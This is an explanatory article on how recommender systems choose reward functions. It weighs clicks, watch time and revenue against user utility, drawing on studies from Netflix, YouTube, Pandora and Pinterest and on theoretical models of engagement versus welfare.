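# Designing reward functions for recommender systems: clicks, revenue and user utility

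## Recommender systems, reward functions and user utility

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large collection to show a particular person. The items may be posts, news stories, songs, films, products or job adverts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query, so it can help people find things they do not yet know exist, such as this morning's news. The systems of the 1990s relied on patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that". Many of the world's largest platforms now use systems developed from these.

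A recommender needs a number to rank items by. The reward function calculates that number from what happens after a recommendation, and training pushes the system to maximise it. Ideally, the reward would equal user utility, meaning how good the recommendations are for the user. Nobody can observe utility directly, so designers optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hope will stand in for it. The usual proxies are clicks, minutes watched and revenue.

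### From a catalogue to a ranked feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) draws on the experience of practitioners at several platforms to describe the basic design that most large recommenders share. Moderators and their tools first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, candidate generation narrows the remaining items, possibly billions, to between a few hundred and a few thousand. A ranking stage then scores each candidate, and the system recommends those with the highest scores. Many systems also re-rank these items by comparing them with one another, for instance to stop one topic or source from filling the screen.

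Candidate generation has to be fast, so it is crude. A common method represents each user and each item as an embedding, a list of numbers learned by a model so that similar things lie close together, and retrieves the items closest to the user. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes this stage as favouring recall over precision, accepting some irrelevant items to avoid losing relevant ones. The ranking stage can remove irrelevant items, but it cannot recover relevant ones that were never retrieved.

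Most of the personalisation happens in ranking. The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed. According to the accompanying documentation, a single model predicts the probability of fifteen actions for every candidate post. These include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post and following its author, but also marking it "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of a later and fuller release of the same code, counts about sixty predictions per post. It also reports that, for a single request, the system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

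A ranking score boils these predictions down to one figure, usually by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Here P is the predicted probability that this user will take the action, and w is the weight the company gives that action. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the chance of a report rises to 0.4%, the score drops to −0.1 and the post ranks lower. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. The claim that spread after X's release, that one report cancels hundreds of likes, was therefore based on a misreading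 of the formula.

The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but people have to choose the weights, which determine how much the probability of a reply counts relative to that of a like. Real scores also include signals that are not predictions of behaviour, such as the credibility of a source.

Engineers often describe ranking by predicted user actions as "optimising for engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement, a loose term, as a set of user behaviours that occur during normal use of a platform and that people believe correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That belief may be wrong in any given case.

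Generative models, which produce recommendations much as a language model produces text, have begun to replace one or more of the stages in recommender systems. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, criticizes the staged design for training each stage separately and judging items one by one, when the user experiences a whole list. *Unifying Generative Recall and Multi-Objective Ranking in a Single Decoder-Only Sequence* (2026) combines retrieval and ranking in one model. This saves computation, but the merged model still scores each candidate on several objectives, so its designers still have to decide what to reward.

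### Reward, policy and the time horizon

A ranking score concerns one item at one moment, but recommendations come in long series, and what a person sees today affects what they do tomorrow. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has terms for describing this. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues apply it to a commercial platform in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a paper largely from Google.

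The state consists of the user's current interests and context, such as the time of day and the device. The system can't observe interests directly, so it estimates them from the user's history. An action is the item or set of items that the system shows. ("Action" also refers to what users do, such as liking a post, but in reinforcement learning it always means what the system does.) A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that maps the state to an action. The reward is the number that the reward function assigns to the result. The user then enters a new state, which depends partly on what the system just showed.

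The policy's job is to make the total of these rewards large over the whole series. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

R is the cumulative reward, r₀ the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on. Suppose a sensational clip earns a reward of 1 now and nothing on the next visit, while the opening episode of a good documentary earns 0.6 now and 0.6 on the next visit. The clip's cumulative reward is 1 whatever the value of γ. The documentary's is 0.6 when γ is 0, because only the present reward counts. It rises to 0.9 when γ is 0.5 and 1.14 when γ is 0.9. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore changes the policy's recommendation from the clip to the documentary, even though the reward function stays the same.

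The ranking score is the special case where γ is 0. Suppose the reward function gives w₁ when the user takes action 1, w₂ when the user takes action 2, and so on. The expected reward from showing an item is then the sum of each weight times the probability of its action, which is the weighted sum above. Sorting by that score maximises the expected immediate reward item by item. A designer can still account for the future by adding a prediction of a future outcome to the sum, such as retention (whether the user returns to the service within a set period).

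None of this determines what the reward should be. Christakopoulou and colleagues complain that most research on reinforcement learning recommenders takes the reward function as given, and often assumes that plentiful engagement data shows how much users value the recommendations. In practice, companies also train these recommenders on logs from earlier versions of the system, which creates further problems.

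### Three accounts of user utility

Judging a proxy requires some idea of what it is a proxy for. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that researchers justify recommenders as satisfying users' preferences, but mostly lack a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. "Good for the user" can mean at least three things: that the recommendations match what people choose, match what they say on reflection that they want, or make their lives go better.

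The appeal to choice comes from economics, where picking one option over another counts as a revealed preference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces this idea to Samuelson in 1938. This approach suits platforms because they record choices. There is also a moral argument for it. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018), Lyngs, Binns and colleagues stage the debate as a dialogue between executives of an invented technology company. The libertarian executive argues that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm got it right, and that a colleague who would rather nudge them towards poetry is being patronising.

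People often choose things they do not want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and that users' choices in the moment can conflict with what they want. A click also reveals a preference only among the options shown on the screen.

Reflection is supposed to correct for this. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. No questionnaire meets this standard. Platforms can only collect answers from people who have thought about a question for a few seconds, and those answers shift with its wording and timing. Regret is also an unreliable guide. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one executive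 objects that the alternative always looks better, and that people who regret nothing may not know what they missed.

What people choose differs in practice from what they prefer on reflection, and Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) measured by how much in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained models to predict both answers. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants either the article with the highest predicted "actual" preference for that person, the one with the highest predicted "ideal" preference, or, in the control group, a random article. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

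Among the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed, 52% chose to read the article matched to their actual preferences, against 40% for the ideal match. Readers of the actual match also enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). However, readers of the ideal match felt better off afterwards (3.91 against 3.20) and said they were somewhat more likely to use the service again. These results are good evidence that the two targets pick different content, but much weaker evidence about whose life went better, because people were rating a single article that they had to read whether or not they had chosen it.

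That last question belongs to the theory of well-being, meaning what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. A hedonist going by the enjoyment scores alone would have to count the paternity scandal as the better recommendation, at least for those few minutes. A desire theorist who counts only well-informed desires ends up close to the reflective account. An objective list depends least on users' choices and opinions, but it is open to the complaint that the platform has no business drawing one up. Well-being is also harder to measure. Stray and colleagues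 call long-term well-being a major open problem, since its effects may take months or years to show.

All three accounts can disagree about the same person. Stray and colleagues describe a user who has asked to see dieting videos, although the platform could infer that she has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Suppose also that in the evenings she mostly clicks on celebrity gossip. A system that follows her choices shows her gossip, one that follows what she says she wants shows her dieting videos, and one that aims at her well-being shows her neither, and perhaps something that puts her in touch with friends. With full information she might not want the dieting videos, so her "real" considered preference might agree with her well-being, but a platform that followed that preference would no longer be going by anything she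 has said.

### Goodhart's law and three videos

Even a designer who has settled on one account has to optimise a proxy for it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people base consequential decisions on it. Stray and colleagues give the example of student test scores, which mean something different when schools use them to decide who moves up a year, because teachers begin teaching to the test.

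In a recommender, the law works in at least two ways. First, designers usually choose a proxy because it correlated with utility in past data, but a system that selects the items with the highest proxy values also selects items that score highly for other reasons, such as a misleading title. Second, creators notice what the system promotes and make more of it. Both can happen even if the original correlation was real. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared more than two million viewings on one commercial platform with the users' own survey ratings. Users who watched more of an item tended to rate it higher, but users who watched the same proportion gave quite different ratings, and a system that selects only on the proportion watched cannot tell those viewings apart.

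The choice of proxy matters even before anyone games it. Take three videos, with invented figures, competing for a single place on a user's screen:

| Video | Chance of a click | Seconds watched per click | Chance that a viewer is satisfied | Expected seconds per showing | Satisfied clicks per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 40 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.08 | 150 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.048 |
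| C | 0.06 | 180 | 0.9 | 10.8 | 0.054 |

The last two columns follow from the others. Expected watch time is the chance of a click times the seconds watched per click, or 0.12 × 40 = 4.8 seconds for A. Satisfied clicks are the chance of a click times the chance that a viewer is satisfied, or 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 for A.

Each reward leads the system to show a different item. A system that maximises click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click, shows A. One that maximises watch time shows B, which gets 12 seconds to C's 10.8. Only a system that maximises satisfied clicks shows C. Over a thousand showings, A brings in 120 clicks and 36 satisfied viewers, while C brings in 60 clicks and 54 satisfied viewers. A team that tracked only clicks would think that switching from C to A had doubled performance, even though the number of satisfied viewers had fallen by a third.

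Satisfied clicks are also a proxy. Satisfaction has to be measured, most likely with a survey, so it is closest to the reflective account of utility. If C were a dieting video and the viewer were the woman with the eating disorder, she might well report that she was satisfied.

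## Why platforms choose clicks, watch time and revenue

The designer of a reward function must first choose its target. Rewarding satisfied clicks would have picked the best of the three videos above, but it requires asking viewers whether they were satisfied, and many never answer. Most large platforms optimise behaviour or money instead. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a theoretical study of how this harms users, attributes the choice to companies rarely collecting data on utility itself.

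### From stars to watch time

When Netflix posted DVDs to its members, it asked them to rate films from one to five stars, and a rating was the main sign that someone had watched the disc (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015, *The Netflix Recommender System*). The company treated recommendation as a matter of predicting those ratings. In 2006 it announced the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars to whoever could make its predictions 10% more accurate. Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, calls this a "proxy question", which Netflix chose because it was easier to evaluate than the recommendations themselves.

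Thousands of teams competed for the Netflix Prize. After a year, the leading team had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, for an improvement of 8.43%, and Netflix began using the two best algorithms. It did not use the entry that won the prize two years later, which blended hundreds of models, because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort and the company had by then moved on from predicting ratings. People also rate inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction of their ratings can be. Amatriain notes that the prize's threshold was fairly close to that limit.

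Streaming let Netflix record what each member played, when, on which device and how intensively, as well as what they passed over. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that the company learned from this data much better ways to help people find something to watch than recommending videos with high predicted ratings.

YouTube's search results and suggestions used to favour videos that attracted views, which in practice meant clicks. In 2012 the company changed both to favour watch time, starting with suggested videos in March and adding search in October. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that the old system had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and added that it created more opportunities for revenue. The company also wanted to grow.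 People were watching four billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day. The new target counted watch time from the next video and from the views that followed it, so creators could not expect to gain just by making their videos shorter.

After the change to search, YouTube summed up its experiments as "less clicking, more watching". Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* later reported the company's claim that watch time had kept growing by 50% a year. More watch time doesn't show whether viewers were happier, since a system that selects for watch time can be expected to produce more of it. It is still plausible that a video people watch is usually better for them than one they abandon. But Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that counting hours gives far too much credit to long television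 series, and that counting the different titles a member discovers probably favours films too much.

### Volume, speed and credit

Data on user behaviour is plentiful. Every item a service shows produces a training example, because the user either clicks it or doesn't. A service with a million users who each see 100 items a day would therefore collect 100 million examples a day, or three billion a month, without surveying anyone. If the same users paid a monthly subscription, their renewal decisions would provide only a million examples a month.

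Clicks also arrive within seconds, whereas a member may take weeks to finish a series. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (2024), Pan, Tang and colleagues explain that waiting for such feedback leaves the policy out of date, and particularly bad at recommending new titles. Engineers can also use logged behaviour to test an algorithm before any user sees it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe giving 100 variants of an algorithm the data up to two days ago, then checking how highly each one ranks the videos that members have played since. They wish these checks predicted the results of live tests more accurately. The checks assume that members would have played the same videos whatever the system had shown them, which puts very different algorithms at a disadvantage.

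Clicks are also easier to attribute to particular recommendations than renewals are. A click can be credited to the item the user clicked, but a renewal comes at the end of a month in which, in the example above, the user saw 3,000 items, and nobody can tell which of them led to it. Some recommendations are only useful because of later ones. Suggesting the first novel in a series, for example, may do little for the user unless the system goes on to suggest the second. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, lists the same difficulties with training on whether users return. The signals are sparse, late and only partly attributable to earlier recommendations.

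Judging recommendations by eye, without a metric, is hard. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to the drama *House of Cards*. Most people prefer the list that includes the original version of the series, but the other list, which leans more towards popular titles, did better in tests. One of the two authors could not tell which of two rankings made for his own account was better. "Better" here means better for viewing and retention, so the example can't show that those are the right things to measure, but it helps explain why engineers trust them over their own taste.

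### How many users a test needs

Companies usually decide between two versions of a recommender with an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random and compares the outcomes. Each group of users is an "arm" of the test. People's behaviour varies a lot, and a small improvement can easily get lost in that variation unless each arm is large. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, a guide from Apple, give the standard rule of thumb:

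n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of independent observations needed in each arm, σ² is the variance of the metric, and δ is the smallest difference the test should be able to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (its power). For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p).

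Suppose one team wants to detect a 1% relative lift in click-through rate, from 5% to 5.05%. Another wants to detect a 0.1% relative lift in monthly retention, from 90% to 90.09%.

| | Click-through rate | Monthly retention |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value (p) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Difference to detect (δ) | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Variance (σ²) | 0.0475 | 0.09 |
| Observations per arm (n) | 3.04 million impressions | 1.78 million users |
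| Users per arm | about 30,000, at 100 impressions each | about 1.8 million |
| Time needed | one day | one month |

The click team can have its answer tomorrow. The retention team needs about 60 times as many users, and has to wait a month.

Most of that gap comes from the size of the lift. Because δ is squared, a lift one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many users, and the retention team could detect a 1% lift with only about 18,000 users per arm. But such lifts are very rare. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say it takes a very meaningful improvement to change Netflix's retention by even 0.1%. Wang and colleagues report gains of about 0.1% in Pinterest's weekly active users from changes the company later deployed. A recommender directly controls what people can click on, but whether they stay also depends on the price, the catalogue and what else is going on in their lives.

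However, 30,000 users is too few, because the formula assumes independent observations. Impressions shown to the same person are correlated, because some people click on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. If each user sees m impressions and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of observations grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 impressions and a correlation of only 0.03, that factor is about 4, so the click test needs around 120,000 users per arm. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, when a test that the simple formula had sized at one week needed four. The click test still needs far fewer users than the retention test.

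Published estimates of the required sample size can also be too low. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that Netflix would need about two million members per arm to measure a difference between 49.95% and 50.05% retention, while the rule of thumb gives four million. With two million, an observed difference of that size would be statistically significant, but the test would miss a real difference of that size about half the time.

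Revenue can be even harder to measure. In a Google post, *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, Najmi (2016) explains that an online service can give most of its product away and earn its revenue from rare events, as when a free photo site sells the occasional print. Metrics based on rare events are noisy. If one impression in a thousand leads to a purchase, detecting a 1% lift in purchases takes 160 million impressions per experiment arm, more than 50 times as many as for clicks. The amounts people spend also vary, which adds more noise. Even a team that cares only about sales therefore has a statistical reason to optimise clicks.

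A metric that responds easily to changes in the algorithm may still be useless. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt expect that the time a Netflix member takes to start playing something would respond to such changes, but they can't say whether a shorter or longer time is better. The time might fall because the recommendations improved, or rise because honest descriptions helped the member skip a few poor choices and find a good one.

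### Adverts, margins and fees

Clicks have a second attraction for companies that sell advertising, which is that advertisers often pay for them. When advertisers bid a price per click, the platform estimates what each advert would earn per showing:

expected revenue = bid × predicted click rate

Suppose a bank bids $2.00 per click for an advert with a predicted click rate of 1%, and a shoe shop bids $0.50 for one with a rate of 6%. The bank's advert is worth 2 cents per showing and the shoe shop's 3 cents, so the shoe shop wins despite its lower bid. In a common form of auction, it then pays just enough to match the runner-up, 2 cents divided by 6%, or about 33 cents per click. Real auctions usually also consider the advert's quality, but the predicted click rate affects both who wins and what they pay, so errors in it cost the platform money. A company that has built good click predictors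 for its adverts can easily use them for the rest of the feed. Pan and colleagues accept that the click-through rate may be a reasonable reward for adverts, where the system is meant to produce clicks. For most other recommendations, they warn that optimising it too heavily can promote clickbait.

Watch time also affects advertising revenue. A platform's advertising income from one user is roughly the hours they spend there, times the adverts per hour, times the price per advert, and the recommender mainly affects the hours. For a company funded by advertising, watch time is therefore a proxy for revenue as well as for utility, so the company can keep using it even if it turns out to be a poor proxy for utility.

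A shop earns a margin on each sale, so its expected profit from showing an item is the chance of a purchase times the margin. If a shopper has a 4% chance of buying a good kettle with a $4 margin and a 3% chance of buying a worse one with an $8 margin, the good kettle earns 16 cents per showing and the worse one 24 cents. A marketplace, where other businesses do the selling, takes a commission on each sale and often charges sellers for prominent placement too. These two sources of income can conflict. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Moshary on an e-commerce platform whose sponsored search results could reduce the total number of sales. The sponsored results were still profitable because the fees exceeded the lost commissions.

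### Quarterly goals and the Pandora experiment

Companies commonly judge their product teams every quarter, in which time a team could run a dozen week-long click tests one after another. Netflix's tests, which look at retention, typically last two to six months. Najmi says the faster approach is appealing because several improvements of 2% or 3% each add up to substantial growth over a year, as long as the service can measure them quickly. Goli and colleagues complain that pressure for quick results limits many experiments to days or weeks, and that many firms call an experiment "long-run" once it reaches statistical significance. A team with a review in March has little reason to pick a metric that won't move until June, or to look for harm that will only appear the following year.

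Harm can take that long to appear, as Goli and colleagues found at the internet radio service Pandora. Listeners could use Pandora free with audio adverts, or pay $4.99 a month to remove them. From June 2014 to April 2016, the company randomly assigned some listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept each person in the same group throughout. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, each got a different combination of advert breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average adverts per break (1, 1.5 or 2). A control group of 10% got the usual schedule. Almost 35 million people took part.

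The group with the heaviest advert schedule heard 5.0 adverts an hour, 84% more than the 2.7 heard by the group with the lightest. This was much less than the planned fourfold difference, because Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot and the experiment covered only its mobile apps.

By the final month, each additional advert per hour had reduced listening time by 2.08% and the number of days people listened by 1.91%. Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or giving it up; only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. In the first month, a 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end of the experiment the reduction was 0.07%. A company that ended the experiment after a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three.

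More advertising also led more listeners to subscribe. Each additional advert per hour raised the share of listeners who were paying at the end by 0.14 percentage points, an increase worth about 0.7 cents per listener per month. But it lowered the share still listening at all by 0.34 points, so Pandora lost more than two listeners for every subscriber it gained.

The company could not have learned this from its ordinary logs. Goli and colleagues tried several standard statistical methods on data from the 18 million listeners in the control group. The methods overstated the loss of listening time, in one case more than fivefold, and predicted that more adverts would reduce subscriptions, whereas the experiment showed an increase. One likely cause is Pandora's limit on how often a person could hear the same advert. Heavy listeners used up the adverts available to them and then heard fewer per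 hour, which made it look as though fewer adverts had caused them to listen more.

### Whether long-run profit protects users

Defenders of these targets often reply that a company can't make money for long from people who dislike its product. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt make this argument for Netflix. They considered maximising revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got from the service, because Netflix's revenue at the time came entirely from monthly fees and members could easily cancel at any time.

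The argument works best when the people who use the service are the ones who pay, can tell when it gets worse, and have somewhere else to go. Even then, cancellations only reflect the opinions of people who are close to leaving. For example, a service that costs $15 a month might have one member who values it at $16 and another who values it at $40. A change that makes it worth $1 more to the first and $20 less to the second keeps both members and the same revenue, but reduces their combined benefit by $19. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt partly answer this by pointing out that happier members, including those who were never going to cancel, also recommend Netflix to their friends. They suspect that this effect could be about as large as the effect on retention, but they have no reliable way to measure it for a particular algorithm, so it can't influence which algorithm wins a test.

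The reply is weaker where advertisers pay, though it still has some support. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment in which annoying display adverts could plausibly cost publishers more than they earned, and Google research which found that people who see more search adverts learn to click on them less. But Pandora's listeners tolerated a lot of advertising. Multiplying adverts per hour by hours of listening suggests that the group with the most adverts per hour still heard roughly 75% more adverts in total than the group with the fewest, even after almost two years in which they could have left. Whether that made heavy advertising profitable depends on how far the price of an advert falls as more are sold, and the researchers' agreement with Pandora prevented them from publishing a full cost-benefit analysis. Still, if a 10% increase in advertising reduces listening by only 0.7%, the threat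 of losing listeners does little to restrain a company.

Habit further weakens the link between satisfaction and profit. People who open an app every evening without thinking count as retained whether or not they are glad they did. Habit also delays the response of people who eventually leave, which may partly explain why Pandora's losses took more than a year to level off.

People also stay on a social network because people they know use it. If a climbing club organises its trips on a network whose feed all its members dislike, anyone who leaves alone misses the trips. The members might all be happier elsewhere and still be counted as retained. People also stay when there is no good alternative, as with a town's only busy marketplace for second-hand goods. Streaming services compete, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt note that licences for films and programmes are often exclusive, so only one service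 may offer the series a person wants to watch.

A company can also increase its profit by predicting how much advertising each user will tolerate. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (2024) describes a second Pandora experiment, which varied the amount of advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. Goli and colleagues used machine learning to predict how different users would respond. They report that reallocating adverts between users on this basis could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, though it might reduce listeners' welfare.

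## Models in which more engagement means less utility

Advertising income gives a company a reason to pursue watch time even when it does users no good. But even a company that cared only about its users could harm them by maximising engagement, if engagement was all it could observe. Theorists have described two main ways this could happen. People may keep watching things they don't value, or the data may show what they chose but not how much they valued it. The models don't prove that any real platform harms its users, but a designer can check whether a platform meets the conditions each model assumes.

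### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a party host. A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may have loved them, or may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach. A host who judges only by what the guest ate will refill the bowl in either case.

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues give each user two decision-makers, with labels borrowed from psychology. The impulsive "system 1" reacts only to the item just consumed. The reflective "system 2" looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Utility means whatever system 2 gets out of the visit, so the model adopts the reflective account of what is good for the user. The user consumes a stream of items one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

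- v̄ (value) is the average benefit of an item that system 2 still wants.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q (span) is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p (moreishness) is the chance that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next, before system 2 can intervene.

A session has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. The user would then like to stop, but each item still has a chance p of pulling them into another. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Together:

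session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform sees only the session length. If sessions grow by one item because span has risen, utility rises by v̄ − W. If they grow by one item because moreishness has risen, utility falls by W. Here are some cases with v̄ = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
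| More that the user wants | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the session from five items to ten can therefore double the user's utility or reduce it to zero. In the last row, a visit would do more harm than good, so the user's system 2 stops opening the app. A platform that kept making its content more moreish would see engagement rise steadily until its users suddenly left. If moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, maximising engagement always leaves the user with zero utility, because session length keeps growing up to the point where the user quits.

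Moreish content can still be good for people, since what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. Utility then rises with session length at first, from 5 when p is 0 to a maximum of 6 when p is 0.5. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and session length is 13.6 items.

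Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and utility can favour different content for only two reasons. The more engaging content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but a lower value. The second can happen without any loss of self-control. For example, if the time spent on each item would be worth 1 elsewhere, a user who watches ten instructional videos worth 1.3 each gets a utility of 3, but would have got 5 from five items worth 2 each. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

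Showing more recommendations at once also makes an impulsive click more likely. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of triggering one, ten thumbnails have a 65% chance of triggering at least one. But more choice also helps system 2 find something good, so the best number for the user depends on both effects. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the number that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although they also construct an exception.

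The model's weakest assumption is probably that people can predict accurately whether a visit will be worth it, and stay away if it won't. Under this assumption, visiting the platform never leaves them worse off than staying away. The model also assumes that users don't change, so nobody forms a habit, and that all the items in a session are drawn from the same mix.

It deliberately simplifies by assuming a well-meaning platform, and adding a profit motive makes the outcome worse. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) finds that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content if that content makes people spend longer on the platform. The incentive disappears with subscriptions, because harmful content lowers what people will pay, but this result assumes that users don't stay simply because others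 do. Competition may not solve the problem either. In the model in *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026), users who leave a dominant platform can end up worse off, because their move leads platforms to show more harmful content.

### What users would do instead

One remedy is to recommend whatever system 2 values most. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* that this can fail because users may not watch what is recommended. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later, but eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight.

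In their model, each item has an enrichment (its real value to the user) and a temptation (its immediate appeal). The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options include things outside the app. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of a quarter and temptation three quarters, and would otherwise be gambling online. The scores below are invented:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
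|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Lecture on language models | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Cat video | 2 | 10 | 8 |

A system that recommends the most enriching item offers the lecture, and the user gambles instead. One that optimises clicks offers the cat video, which is better than gambling. The best recommendation is the science show, the most enriching item that the user will pick. If the alternative were revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 12 and a temptation of 2, the lecture would become the best recommendation, because the user would ignore it and revise.

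Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 users. When the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, recommending by clicks beat recommending by enrichment alone. Their method, which balances the two, did best in every scenario they report. But it requires an estimate of how enriching people's alternatives are, which a platform would probably have to get from surveys. They also tested it on real film ratings, but had to simulate which films people had been offered and turned down.

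Users could also try to train the algorithm by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how hard this is when system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. If a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a better one for four, the user has to refuse the tempting one more than 60% of the time before the better one brings the platform more viewing. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only people who plan far enough ahead will do it, and everyone else will be shown whatever keeps them watching longest. Shirali shows that a small, deliberately tedious signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce the foresight required.

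### Popular and niche content

Users can lose utility even if they have perfect self-control. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar model users who return repeatedly, each time choosing between the best item on offer and doing something else. Popular items have about the same positive value for everyone. Niche items are worth nothing on average, but a minority of users love them. The platform doesn't know at first who those users are, and can only learn from what people choose.

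The loss arises because a choice shows only that the user preferred an item to the alternatives, not by how much. A fan of silent films who settles for a sitcom looks as engaged as one who has found a silent film. A system that ranks by predicted engagement will fill a new user's screen with popular items, and if it never shows the niche ones, it can't identify the users who would love them.

In an invented example, a service shows two items per visit. If both are popular, every user plays one on 80% of visits and gains 1 unit of utility from each play. One user in ten is a niche fan, who would also play a niche item on 80% of visits but gain 6 units from each play. Replacing one popular item with a niche one reduces plays only slightly, because most people still have something to watch. The fans choose the niche item, and the other nine in ten users now play something on 76% of visits instead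 of 80%.

Ten such visits are enough to identify nearly all the fans. During those visits, average engagement is 4.5% lower than with popular items only. The platform then shows each group what it likes. Engagement returns to 80%, and average utility per visit rises from 0.8 to 1.2, a 50% gain that lasts as long as the users stay on the platform.

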